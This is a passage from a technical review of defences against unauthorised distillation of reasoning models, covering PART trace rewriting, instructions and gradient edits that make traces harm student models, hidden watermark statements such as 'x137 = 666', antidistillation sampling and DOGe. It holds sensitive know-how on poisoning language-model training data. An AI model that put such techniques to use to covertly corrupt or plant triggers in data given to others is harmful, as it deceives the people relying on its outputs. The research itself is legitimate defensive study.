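The damage doesn't grow or shrink steadily with the size of the student. The 14B student lost the most points on average and the 32B student the fewest. The 32B result alone is weak evidence that very large students resist PART, and the students differ in more than size, because two of the smaller ones started from versions of Qwen that specialise in maths. The 1.5B student fell from 29.80% to 25.88% on GPQA-Diamond, which left little room for a further drop because guessing among four options scores 25%.

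More data did not make up for the rewriting. Ding and colleagues trained students on subsets of different sizes from OpenThoughts-114k and found that students learned less from many rewritten traces than from a smaller number of original ones. The results in the table suggest the same thing. Moving from the 17,000-trace set to the 114,000-trace set raised the 7B maths student's average by 6.1 points with original traces, but by only 1.3 points with rewritten ones. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems and each was rewritten by a different model.

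### The rewriting model and its cost

Sending every trace through GPT-4o would be expensive, so Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o's rewrites to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This model rewrites each segment separately, and the defender joins the results. When the teacher is DeepSeek R1, the smaller model adds less than 1% to the number of weights and about 4% to the computation.

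The 4% probably comes from dividing the rewriting model's 1.5 billion weights by the 37 billion, out of 671 billion, that R1 uses for each token. If so, the same rewriting model would add about 21% overhead to a teacher that uses 7 billion weights per token.

Rewriting also adds a delay that the 4% figure doesn't include. The rewriting model can't put a conclusion first until the teacher has reached it, so the user has to wait for the end of each segment. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite this kind of latency as a reason to avoid rewriting altogether.

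The small model rewrote the traces for OpenThoughts-114k, and the large falls in the last row of the table show that its rewrites can make traces teach less, but only one student was tested. The results for students of other sizes come from GPT-4o's rewrites, so nobody has shown that the small model's rewrites work on a 32B student.

### What the experiments leave open

The most serious omission is an undistilled baseline. Without it, the table shows that students learned less from the rewritten traces but not how much they still learned. If a student scores $b$ before distillation, $A$ after training on original traces and $A'$ after training on rewritten ones, the share of the gain that it keeps is

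$$\frac{A'-b}{A-b}.$$

The 32B student's AIME scores were $A=54.17$ and $A'=46.88$. If it scored zero before distillation, it kept 87% of the gain. Li and colleagues measured 16.7% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model before training, and with that baseline the share is 81%. Ding and colleagues started from the version without instruction tuning, which probably scored lower. So a distiller with a 32B student probably kept more than four fifths of the improvement on AIME, and PART falls far short of making it pointless to buy the traces. For the 14B student, the same range of baselines gives 34% to 59%, so the estimate depends heavily on the missing baseline score.

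Ding and colleagues also didn't test either change alone, so the falls could come mostly from the new order, the new wording, or the combination. If reordering causes nearly all of the falls, a defender could keep the teacher's "perhaps" and "wait", which show readers where it was unsure.

A third possibility is that rewriting itself causes some of the harm to the student. GPT-4o may drop a step or blur a calculation while it edits, and the student may learn less well from its wording than from R1's. *DistillGuard* (2026) treats ordinary paraphrasing as a defence in its own right, on the theory that varying style and structure hides the teacher's exact way of writing. Ding and colleagues could have tested this with traces that GPT-4o had paraphrased without removing self-talk or changing the order. Without that comparison, paraphrasing remains a possible cause of part of PART's effect.

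No one seems to have independently replicated PART's results. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) judge that PART preserves meaning better than its predecessors but has "limited anti-distillation effects". Their main experiments compare their method with two other defences but not with PART, so this is an opinion about the published results. It seems fair for the 32B student but rather harsh for the 14B one.

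The original experiments also assume a simple distiller. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that the distiller in Ding and colleagues' tests asks each question once and trains on the traces it receives, without filtering them or trying to restore their order.

### Can people still read the traces?

Ding and colleagues compared PART's traces with short summaries of each segment to see which preserved more of the original. They split the original traces into pieces and searched for each piece in the new versions using fuzzy text matching. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, they found 91% of the pieces in PART's traces and 18% in the summaries. They found 88% in the traces produced by the small rewriting model.

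This test shows that the material is still there, but it is weak evidence of readability. The search looks for each sentence anywhere in the new trace, so a trace with all its sentences in random order would score 100%, even though PART is supposed to improve on such a trace.

A second test used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For each original trace, Ding and colleagues searched all the rewritten traces and summaries for the one with the closest embedding. It was PART's version of the same trace in 90.1% of cases and a summary of that trace in 7.3%. The average similarity to the originals was 0.950 for PART's traces and 0.889 for the summaries, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. PART's traces scored higher, as expected, since they keep most of the original sentences, but the summaries were not much lower on this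 measure.

The only evidence from people is a questionnaire that 31 participants completed. Each participant compared four pairs of traces and chose the more informative trace in each pair or called it a tie. Two pairs set an original against PART's version, and two set PART's version against a summary, giving 62 judgements of each type across a sample of 50 traces. Most participants considered PART's versions about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred PART's versions to the summaries.

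Readers did not feel they had lost much, which is encouraging, but they only gave an impression of how much information a trace contained. They did not have to find a mistake, explain a step or solve a similar problem, which are the tasks for which a user would want the full reasoning. The questionnaire also can't show whether stating conclusions first makes mistakes harder to notice, which could happen because the reader already knows what each calculation is supposed to show.

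### Recognising the traces by their vocabulary

PART's rewriting is easy to detect. Self-talk keywords fall from 2.9% of the original traces to 0.4% of the rewritten ones. A simple classifier that applies a threshold to the count of these words correctly flags 88.3% of the rewritten material and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage. If a student trained on PART's traces also avoids self-talk, the teacher's owner could recognise it, much as a watermark identifies the source of a text. But a shortage of "Hmm" and "Wait" would be weak evidence against a particular company. Many models unconnected to PART write in plain statements, and a developer might remove self-talk simply to save tokens.

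The word count is at least as useful to the distiller. Hartman and colleagues argue that a defence should be hard to detect, because distillers can filter out traces they recognise as altered. A distiller who knows how R1 normally writes can notice without a classifier that thousands of its traces contain almost no "Wait".

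## Can a second language model rewrite traces so that students do worse?

Ding and colleagues decided in advance what their rewriting model should change. In work released in February 2026, Ma and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis gave a language model a finished trace and let it decide how to make the trace bad for distillation. They then tested whether searching for better instructions, or editing directly with gradients, would do more harm to students. Their best instruction hurts students far more than PART does, but it calls for reasoning that is obscure to ordinary readers.

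### The two conditions

Write $S_{\text{clean}}$ for a student trained on the original traces, $S_R$ for the same student trained on rewritten ones, $T$ for the teacher and $T_R$ for the teacher with rewriting switched on. Ma and colleagues want

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R)>\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le\epsilon,$$

with a large $\delta$ and a small $\epsilon$. Suppose the student reaches 60% with clean traces and 25% with rewritten ones, while the teacher slips from 90% to 89%. The defence then passes with $\delta=30$ and $\epsilon=2$, measured in percentage points.

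The defender can't add examples to the distiller's dataset, and it has to rewrite each trace when the request arrives, without knowing what else the distiller will ask. In most research on data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker can plan its changes across a whole dataset.

The condition on the teacher covers only the final answer, so a defence can satisfy it with a trace that nobody can follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking" when criticising antidistillation sampling, and argues that researchers should also test whether traces are fluent and usable. Ma and colleagues require a rewritten trace to keep its meaning and pass reasonable quality checks, though neither inequality includes this requirement.

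### Instructions for the rewriter

The simplest method gives the rewriting model a two-sentence instruction to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation while maintaining the correct final answer" and to add no conversational text. The instruction doesn't explain what makes a trace unhelpful, so the method relies on the model to work that out.

The second method searches for a better instruction. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, receives the instructions tried so far with their scores, and proposes new ones. The score of an instruction $p$ is the average fall in accuracy across a set $P$ of proxy students:

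$$f(p)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{S\in P}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_p)\right],$$

where $S_p$ is a proxy trained on traces rewritten under instruction $p$. If three proxies lose 40, 30 and 20 points, the instruction scores 30.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds with six new instructions in each, three from the usual procedure and three variations on the best instruction so far. For each instruction, they rewrote 100 traces, trained three proxies with between 1 and 3 billion weights, and tested them on 100 other problems. None of the proxies was among the students in the final experiments. With only 100 test problems, chance can easily shift a score by a few points, so the top-scoring instruction may not be better than those that scored just below it.

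The winning instruction, which doesn't mention distillation, is to reformulate the deductions in an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon", with the stated effect of "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience". Such an instruction could win because the score rewards only damage to students and gives no credit for clarity.

### Editing with gradients

The third method changes the trace without a rewriting model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a defender can calculate how a small change to those numbers would affect a proxy student.

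Let $E$ be the embeddings of a whole trace, and $\theta'$ the proxy's weights after one training step on that trace. The defender wants the proxy with weights $\theta'$ to have a high loss $L_{\text{test}}$ on separate test examples. It therefore repeats the update

$$E^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(E^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{E^{(k)}}L_{\text{test}}\right)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number moves up or down by $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps each number within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the limit on the teacher's loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues used $\alpha=0.08$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and ten rounds.

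Suppose the word "adds" has the embedding (0.40, 0.10), and the gradient always points up for the first number and down for the second. After three rounds the embedding is (0.64, −0.14). The fourth round would take it to (0.72, −0.22), but the limit stops it at (0.65, −0.15), and it stays there in later rounds.

No token has exactly this embedding, so the defender replaces it with the nearest real token. If that is "sums", at (0.70, −0.20), then "sums" replaces "adds" in the trace. If "adds" is still the nearest token, the trace doesn't change. Ma and colleagues mask the final answer during this process so that the updates can't change it.

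They tested three versions. The Hessian-based version estimates how the altered trace would change the proxy's test loss, which requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation. A robust version adds random noise to the proxy's weights before calculating the gradient, so that the result depends less on the exact weights. The first-order version avoids second derivatives by maximising the proxy's loss on the trace itself. In effect, it looks for words to which the proxy assigns low probability, in the hope that they will also be harmful to the student.

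### Effects on students

In the main experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the rewriter was OpenAI's much larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Ma and colleagues used SFT to train three small students on the rewritten traces. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Traces | Teacher (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
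|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.8 / 64.8 | 30.1 / 8.2 | 57.7 / 15.4 | 74.9 / 44.2 |
| Plain instruction | 91.2 / 86.7 | 9.6 / 6.1 | 17.5 / 7.7 | 20.1 / 15.2 |
| Optimised instruction | 91.6 / 87.1 | 5.9 / 5.3 | 8.6 / 8.2 | 13.6 / 13.7 |
| First-order gradient | 88.8 / 64.8 | 15.2 / 5.9 | 40.0 / 11.2 | 38.4 / 24.1 |
| Hessian-based gradient | 88.8 / 64.8 | 19.9 / 6.5 | 47.9 / 13.2 | 61.6 / 32.3 |
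| Robust Hessian-based gradient | 88.8 / 64.8 | 15.0 / 6.2 | 41.4 / 10.8 | 55.0 / 27.7 |

With the optimised instruction, every student scores below 20% on both tests. The Qwen student drops the most, from 74.9% to 13.6% on GSM8K. That is a fall of 61.3 percentage points, or 82% in relative terms, though Ma and colleagues report it as a reduction of "61.3%". On MATH, scores below 20% are weaker evidence that the instruction works, because both Llama students scored below 20% even with clean traces.

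Most of the damage comes from the plain instruction, so a provider could get most of the protection without training any proxies. The search lowers scores by a further 4 to 9 points on GSM8K but adds almost nothing on MATH, where the 3B student did slightly worse with the plain instruction. This makes sense, since the search used only GSM8K problems.

On GSM8K and MATH, the optimised instruction hurt every student's performance more than antidistillation sampling and DOGe did. Those two defences change how the teacher writes, and they lowered the teacher's accuracy in these tests. The plain instruction harmed the 1B student slightly less than antidistillation sampling did. The optimised instruction still harmed students when the distiller paraphrased the traces or gave more weight to their informative steps.

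The effect was smaller outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, students lost 9 to 13 points, and on the harder MMLU-Pro they lost 4 to 13. Ma and colleagues describe the MMLU-Pro scores as close to the 10% expected from guessing. That description fits the 1B student, which scored 11.0%, but the other two scored 17.3% and 18.3%.

Ma and colleagues don't report how these three students score without distillation. They instead compare training on the rewritten traces with discarding the traces and training only on final answers. Students trained only on answers scored from 4.2% to 6.1% on GSM8K, so discarding the rewritten traces would not have helped the distiller. But SFT on bare answers teaches a student to answer immediately without reasoning first, and the same student may well have done better before any training. The comparison therefore can't show whether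 training on the rewritten traces was worse than no distillation.

### Why the gradients did less damage

It seems odd that a vague request in English works better than an explicit calculation of harm. Ma and colleagues say that explaining this is outside the scope of their work, but their results offer some clues.

Part of the problem may be that the calculation fits the proxy too closely. The robust version, which differs from the ordinary Hessian-based one only in adding random noise to the proxy's weights, did more damage in all six comparisons. This suggests that the ordinary version probably relied on details of the proxy that other students don't share. The gradient methods also used a single proxy, whereas the search for instructions used three.

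The approximation is another likely weakness, because it considers one small training step on one trace, while the real students went through the whole collection four times. The search for instructions avoided this gap by training proxies and measuring their accuracy afterwards. The first-order version, which doesn't model training, beat the ordinary Hessian-based version in every comparison. This suggests that the compute-intensive second derivatives provided little useful information about what students would learn.

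A gradient method is also limited to replacing tokens one for one, so it can't merge two steps, drop an explanation or restructure a sentence. On GSM8K it changed a little over 100 tokens per trace on average. Ma and colleagues also tried a more restricted variant that chooses replacement tokens directly, without moving through the space between them, and changes only 30 per trace. It reduced students' GSM8K scores by just 3 to 10 points, which they suspect is because it changed so few tokens.

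### The teacher's improvement

With the optimised instruction, the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K, 22 on MATH and 34.7 on MMLU-Pro, where it more than doubled. Ma and colleagues explain that gpt-oss-120b corrected mistakes as it rewrote the traces. The improved answers are therefore partly the rewriter's, and the teacher itself got no better at solving problems.

The length limit may also have contributed. The teacher could write at most 2,048 tokens for a MATH problem before the researchers prompted it for a final answer, and reasoning models often need more than that for a hard problem. If the teacher reached the limit before finishing, a strong rewriter could complete the solution from the partial trace.

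The benefit disappears when the rewriter is no stronger than the teacher, as a further experiment on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B as the student confirms.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher accuracy, clean → rewritten (%) | Student accuracy, clean → rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8 → 89.3 | 57.7 → 23.6 |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

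The last row is the closest to a real provider's position, because a company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. The teacher loses a negligible 0.2 points, and the student loses 34.6. The defence still greatly harms the student without a superior rewriter, but the headline results overstate what a leading developer should expect.

On MATH, rewriting raised the share of correct answers by 22 points, but students still learned less from the rewritten traces. This fits the earlier evidence that the correctness of a solution has little to do with how much students learn from it.

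### What a rewritten trace looks like

Take a simple problem: four notebooks cost £3 each and a pen costs £2, so how much change is left from £20? An ordinary trace might be:

> The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds. With the pen, that makes 12 + 2 = 14. The change is 20 − 14 = 6 pounds.

A rewriter that follows the optimised instruction might produce something like this:

> The aggregate valuation of the quaternary set of bound paper artefacts, augmented by that of the solitary inscribing implement, constitutes an outlay of 14. The residual remittance, being the complement of said outlay with respect to the tendered sum, is accordingly 6.

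In this invented example, the rewritten trace keeps the answer and the logic, and a patient reader can work out what it means. But its vocabulary is now strange, and it omits the intermediate result 12 and all three written calculations.

Ma and colleagues didn't test features of the rewriting separately, so it's uncertain which of these changes harms students. The instruction suggests that vocabulary is responsible. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also treat dense jargon as a separate harmful style, alongside deliberate digressions, false starts and rambling scratchpad-style writing. They describe jargon as changing the wording but not the meaning.

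Rewritten traces are less predictable. Ma and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that it averaged 2.33 for original traces and 3.79 for traces rewritten with the optimised instruction. The typical probability of the next token therefore fell from 43% to 26%. A small student might spend much of its training learning to write unusual words like "remittance".

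But unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. Traces from the plain instruction had an even higher perplexity, 4.24, but did less damage on GSM8K. The first-order gradient method, which selects surprising tokens, did less damage than either instruction. Chen and colleagues also found that rewriting explanations in symbolic logic lowered a small student's GSM8K score by only about 6 points, so it is hard to attribute a fall of 49 points to unfamiliar wording alone.

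Comparing rewritten traces with traces written in jargon from the start suggests that missing steps matter. Ma and colleagues gave the 7B teacher almost the same instruction and asked it to use jargon while solving the problems. Students trained on these traces scored within about 3 points of students trained on clean ones. When the same 7B model instead solved the problems normally and then rewrote its traces, the Llama-3.2-3B student's score fell from 57.7% to 30.2%.

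One possible explanation is that a model writing in jargon from the start still has to do its calculations in the trace, so it keeps the intermediate results a student needs, whereas a model rewriting a finished solution already has the answer and can skip them. Alternatively, the 7B model may have ignored the request for jargon while solving problems. Counting the intermediate results and technical words in both sets of traces would help decide between these explanations.

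Ma and colleagues measured readability by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google language model, to score 150 traces from 1 to 5.

| Traces | Coherence | Naturalness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Plain instruction | 3.19 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Optimised instruction | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.73 |

The optimised instruction looks much better than the plain one here, which may be a more valuable result of the search than the extra damage to students. But the scores are a poor guide to how well the traces would serve customers. No people took part in the evaluation, and a language model can easily fill in a skipped step because it has read vast amounts of technical prose. The instruction explicitly aims to confuse people who aren't specialists. If the rewriter follows this instruction, the trace will confuse many of the readers a provider would want to show it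 to.

### Do stronger students lose more?

Ma and colleagues report that performance falls more in stronger students, and suggest that this is because capable models learn the corrupted reasoning more effectively. This would be good news for defenders, because the most dangerous distillers presumably have the best students.

The GSM8K results don't really support this claim. From weakest to strongest on clean traces, the three students lost 24.2, 49.1 and 61.3 points, which were 80%, 85% and 82% of their clean-trace scores. The stronger students lost more points mostly because they started with higher scores. The weakest started at 30.1%, so it couldn't have lost 49 points. The stronger students still finished ahead of the weaker ones.

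On MATH the relative falls do grow, from 35% to 47% to 69%. But the weakest student solved only 8.2% of the problems with clean traces, so small differences have a large effect on its relative fall. The strongest student was the only one from the Qwen family, and it has half as many weights as the larger Llama model. Three students are too few to separate the effect of ability from other differences between the families.

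An experiment with stronger students gives better evidence that rewriting can do serious harm. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to solve problems and follow instructions, and this time measured their undistilled baselines. After training on traces rewritten with the optimised instruction, Qwen3-4B fell from 95.3% to 43.9% on GSM8K and from 82.3% to 27.0% on MATH. The Llama student fell from 86.5% to 30.4% on GSM8K and from 48.1% to 15.5% on MATH. A distiller who paid for these traces would end up with a much worse model than before, so the rewriting meets the stricter standard of leaving the student at or below its undistilled baseline.

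This test is less realistic because Qwen3-4B was already more accurate than the 7B teacher on both sets of problems, so nobody would have had a reason to distil from that teacher. Ma and colleagues also don't report how these students did after training on clean traces, and fine-tuning a capable model on a weaker one's solutions can do harm by itself. Traces from DOGe lowered the accuracy of these two students by 7 to 11 points, compared with at most 6 for the smaller students on the same tests. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore account for some of the loss, though it is unlikely to account for 50 points.

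These two students' GSM8K scores fell by 54% and 65% in relative terms, less than those of the weaker three, although the different baselines make the comparison rough. These results don't show how a student with 32 billion or more weights would respond, and PART had its weakest effect on a student of that size.

### Watermarks

The same rewriting model can plant a watermark, which helps a provider prove that distillation took place but doesn't prevent the student from learning. Ma and colleagues told the rewriter to keep the logical steps and the answer unchanged and to hide an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", in 10% of the traces. A provider can later prompt a suspect model with "x137 =" and see whether it completes the statement. With 20 such queries, they detected the watermark in 99% to 100% of trials, depending on the student, with false alarms in at most 2%. With five queries,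 detection fell to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed at 98% or higher for the other two students. The students' accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 1.2 points of their accuracy with clean traces. If the rewriter processed all the traces and not just the marked 10%, this also suggests that a faithful rewrite does students little harm, and that the damage from the other instructions comes from the specific changes they request.

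## Can the teacher itself generate traces that teach less?

A defender can avoid the delay of rewriting traces by changing which tokens the teacher generates, but this can lead the teacher itself to a wrong answer. Antidistillation sampling adjusts the teacher's token probabilities as the teacher generates each trace. Two later methods, DOGe and Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters, train a similar adjustment into the teacher beforehand.

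### Image classifiers that resist distillation

The idea is older than reasoning models. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label. For a photo of a cat, it might give 0.90 to "cat", 0.08 to "dog" and 0.02 to "truck". The small probabilities help a student model learn because they show that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

In *Undistillable* (2021), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a "nasty teacher", a classifier that still ranks the right label first but gives misleading probabilities to the others. For a picture of a cat, it might give 0.60 to "cat", 0.35 to "truck" and 0.05 to "dog". They rewarded the teacher for correct labels and for disagreeing with an ordinary classifier. A customer who needs only the top label loses nothing, while a student that copies the probabilities learns that cats resemble trucks. *Stingy Teacher* (2022), by an overlapping group,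 reported that revealing only a few of the probabilities can make distillation fail.

Some researchers still protect probabilities directly. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned matrix that transforms a language model's output scores to remove information useful for distillation. But as Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOGe*, most language model customers receive only text. To affect a distiller who trains on that text, the defender has to change the probabilities enough to change the words.

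### Scoring tokens by the harm they do

Savani and colleagues released antidistillation sampling in April 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. Their derivation starts with the effect of one training step on a proxy student with weights $\theta_P$.

Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a separate set of the teacher's traces, which the distiller doesn't train on. One step of SFT on a token $x_{t+1}$ moves the proxy's weights by $\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)$ to new values $\theta_P^{+}$. The harm from that step is the increase in the separate loss:

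$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\ell(\theta_P^{+})-\ell(\theta_P).$$

The defender wants the teacher to favour tokens with a high $\Delta$. Calculating $\Delta$ directly is infeasible, because the defender would have to train and test the proxy separately for each of the 100,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary, and repeat this at every position.

The first simplification is to consider a very small step. If the weights move by $\eta v$, the loss changes by approximately $\eta\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),v\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean the inner product (multiply the matching entries of two lists and add the results). Here $v$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability, so dividing by $\eta$ gives

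$$\lim_{\eta\to0}\frac{\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{\eta}=\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle.$$

The first gradient is the direction in which the separate loss rises fastest. The other is the direction in which training on the token moves the weights. A token is harmful if the two directions agree.

The first gradient is the same for every token, so the defender can calculate it once, in advance. Call it $g$. The other gradient still seems to need a separate calculation for every token, but the inner product can also be read the other way round, as the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the weights move in the direction $g$. The defender can estimate that rate by moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ each way:

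$$\log p(\cdot\,;\theta_P\pm\varepsilon g)=\log p(\cdot\,;\theta_P)\pm\varepsilon\langle g,\nabla\log p\rangle+\text{terms in }\varepsilon^2\pm\dots$$

Subtracting one version from the other cancels the terms in $\varepsilon^2$ and leaves the finite-difference estimate

$$\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

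In practice, the defender keeps two copies of the proxy, one made slightly worse and the other slightly better. Given the text so far, one forward pass through each copy produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two passes are enough to compute all the penalties. A token's penalty is positive if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does.

Suppose the next word must be either "So" or "Next". With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the value Savani and colleagues used, the worse copy gives "Next" a probability of 0.505 and the better copy gives it 0.495. The penalty for "Next" is $(\ln 0.505-\ln 0.495)/0.02\approx+1$. The probabilities for "So" are reversed, so its penalty is about −1.

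Savani and colleagues also calculated the inner product exactly, without the finite-difference shortcut. The exact penalty worked about as well as the approximate one, but sampling was around eight times slower because the exact calculation was incompatible with a standard way of speeding up transformers.

### The adjusted sampling rule

The teacher then chooses token $w$ as the next one with probability

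$$\frac{p(w\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)^{1/\tau}\;e^{\lambda\widehat{\Delta}(w\mid x_{1:t})}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, as in ordinary sampling, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defence. If $\lambda=0$, the teacher samples normally.

Suppose the teacher gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Next" 0.4, with the penalties above, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\tau=1$. The weight of "So" becomes $0.6\times e^{-0.5}\approx0.364$, and that of "Next" becomes $0.4\times e^{0.5}\approx0.659$. Dividing both weights by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.36 for "So" and 0.64 for "Next", so "Next" is now the more likely word.

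That choice matters little, but the rule also applies to numbers. If the teacher gives the correct number a probability of 0.999 and a wrong one 0.001, the same penalties raise the chance of an error from 0.1% to about 0.27%. A similar increase at every step of a long solution could noticeably reduce the teacher's accuracy.

The formula also suggests why the method can produce nonsense. It multiplies the odds between two tokens by $e^{\lambda(\widehat{\Delta}_1-\widehat{\Delta}_2)}$, and the penalties have no upper limit. If $\lambda$ times the difference is 10, the odds change by a factor of about 22,000, enough to make a one-in-100,000 token common. Large penalties are most likely for tokens to which the proxy assigns low probability, because those tokens produce the largest gradients. Only the teacher's own probabilities then protect against irrelevant words.

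### What the defence costs the teacher

In their main experiments, Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They tested on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and compared their method with ordinary sampling at increasing temperatures, which also makes the teacher less accurate but isn't designed to hinder the student's learning.

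The first small loss of teacher accuracy comes with a much larger loss for the student. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same amount didn't hurt the student at all.

The stricter goal requires a much larger loss of teacher accuracy. The student fell below its undistilled baseline only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to about 70%. With temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy had to drop to about 20%. Antidistillation sampling is clearly better than random noise, but a teacher whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% gives three times as many wrong answers. By comparison, when Ma and colleagues had a 120B teacher rewrite its own traces, the teacher lost 0.2 points and its student lost 34.6.

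Savani and colleagues also checked that the penalties contain information about harm to the student. They shuffled the penalties among the tokens and randomly flipped their signs, which keeps the disturbance the same size but makes it meaningless. This was a stronger baseline than high temperature, but the real penalties still gave a better trade-off. During training, the student's loss fell on the altered traces and rose on the separate traces, so the student could learn the altered traces but learned the wrong things from them.

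In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026), Dao, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same teacher, proxy and student. Their student scored 43.5% before distillation. Interpolating between their settings suggests that antidistillation sampling lowers the student's score below 43.5% when the teacher's accuracy is about 70%, which is close to the original result.

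However, they didn't reproduce the early gain, where the student lost accuracy while the teacher lost little. With the teacher at 89.2%, the student averaged 60.5% over three runs, compared with 57.5% after ordinary sampling at about the same teacher accuracy. On MATH, the student scored between 13.1% and 14.0% at all four strengths of the defence they tried, about the same as with ordinary sampling. Their limit of 1,024 tokens per solution may have contributed, since Savani and colleagues allowed 2,048 for MATH.

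### Broken fragments and mixed languages

A summary of an April 2025 talk by Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind the method, describes the loss of text quality as "moderate". The sample traces that Savani and colleagues published suggest that the loss depends heavily on the strength of the defence.

When the teacher's accuracy is 82.0%, a trace about saving for a wallet is easy to read. It makes one slip, "1000 minus 95", corrects it immediately, and later mentions "Stingy Betty" for no apparent reason. At 70.8% accuracy, a trace about the price of paintings consists mostly of the word "fiber", followed by an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations. After the trace, the model writes a clean worked solution and gets the right answer. A trace from high-temperature sampling at about the same accuracy confuses two quantities but is still in plain English.

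These are only single examples, but 70.8% is close to the point where the student falls below its undistilled baseline. If the painting trace is typical, the defence makes distillation pointless only when the trace is also useless to readers.

Dao and colleagues give more examples, chosen to illustrate the problem. In one, the teacher correctly solves a problem about milk while repeating "piston" about 300 times. In another, it repeats Chinese characters around 900 times while answering an English question about jelly. With the teacher at about 84% accuracy, a trace about four books has a meaningless word added to every line and later about 23 lines of similar junk. All these solutions end with the right answer, so they would count as correct on a test of teacher accuracy.

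To measure how common such problems are, Dao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score the fluency of 100 traces per setting from 1 to 100. The average for antidistillation sampling fell from 96.4 at the weakest setting to 36.6 at the strongest. They instructed the judge to score any trace with non-English characters below 25, so one stray Chinese character counts almost as much as a page of them. The low averages therefore show that many traces had something wrong, but not how many were unreadable.

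### DOGe: training the last layer

DOGe (Defensive Output Generation), which Li, Tan and colleagues released in May 2025, modifies the teacher before deployment. It trains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Tianlong Chen worked on both DOGe and the nasty teacher, and their objectives are similar. DOGe aims to keep the teacher's answers correct while making the reasoning that leads to them differ from an ordinary model's.

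To measure disagreement, DOGe uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $P_T$ and those of a proxy $P_i$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_i)=\sum_x P_T(x)\log\frac{P_T(x)}{P_i(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the teacher puts more probability on tokens that the proxy considers unlikely. With $N$ proxies, the training loss at position $t$ is

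$$L_t=L_{\text{SFT},t}-\beta\,m_t\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_i).$$

The first term trains the teacher on its own original solutions. The mask $m_t$ is 1 in the trace and 0 in the final answer, so training rewards disagreement with the proxies only in the trace. The divergence has a minus sign here because Li, Tan and colleagues say that they maximise it, although they print a plus sign, which would make the teacher more like the proxies.

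Text that a weak student finds hard to predict can still help it, because the student learns from a good teacher by seeing things it wouldn't have expected. Antidistillation sampling at least estimates whether a token would make the proxy worse on other problems, while DOGe rewards any difference between the teacher's predictions and the proxy's.

Li, Tan and colleagues offer a theorem that they say guarantees students will do worse. But it assumes that raising the divergence from the proxies also makes the traces hard for other students to learn from. This is most of what the theorem is meant to prove, so the case for DOGe rests on the experiments.

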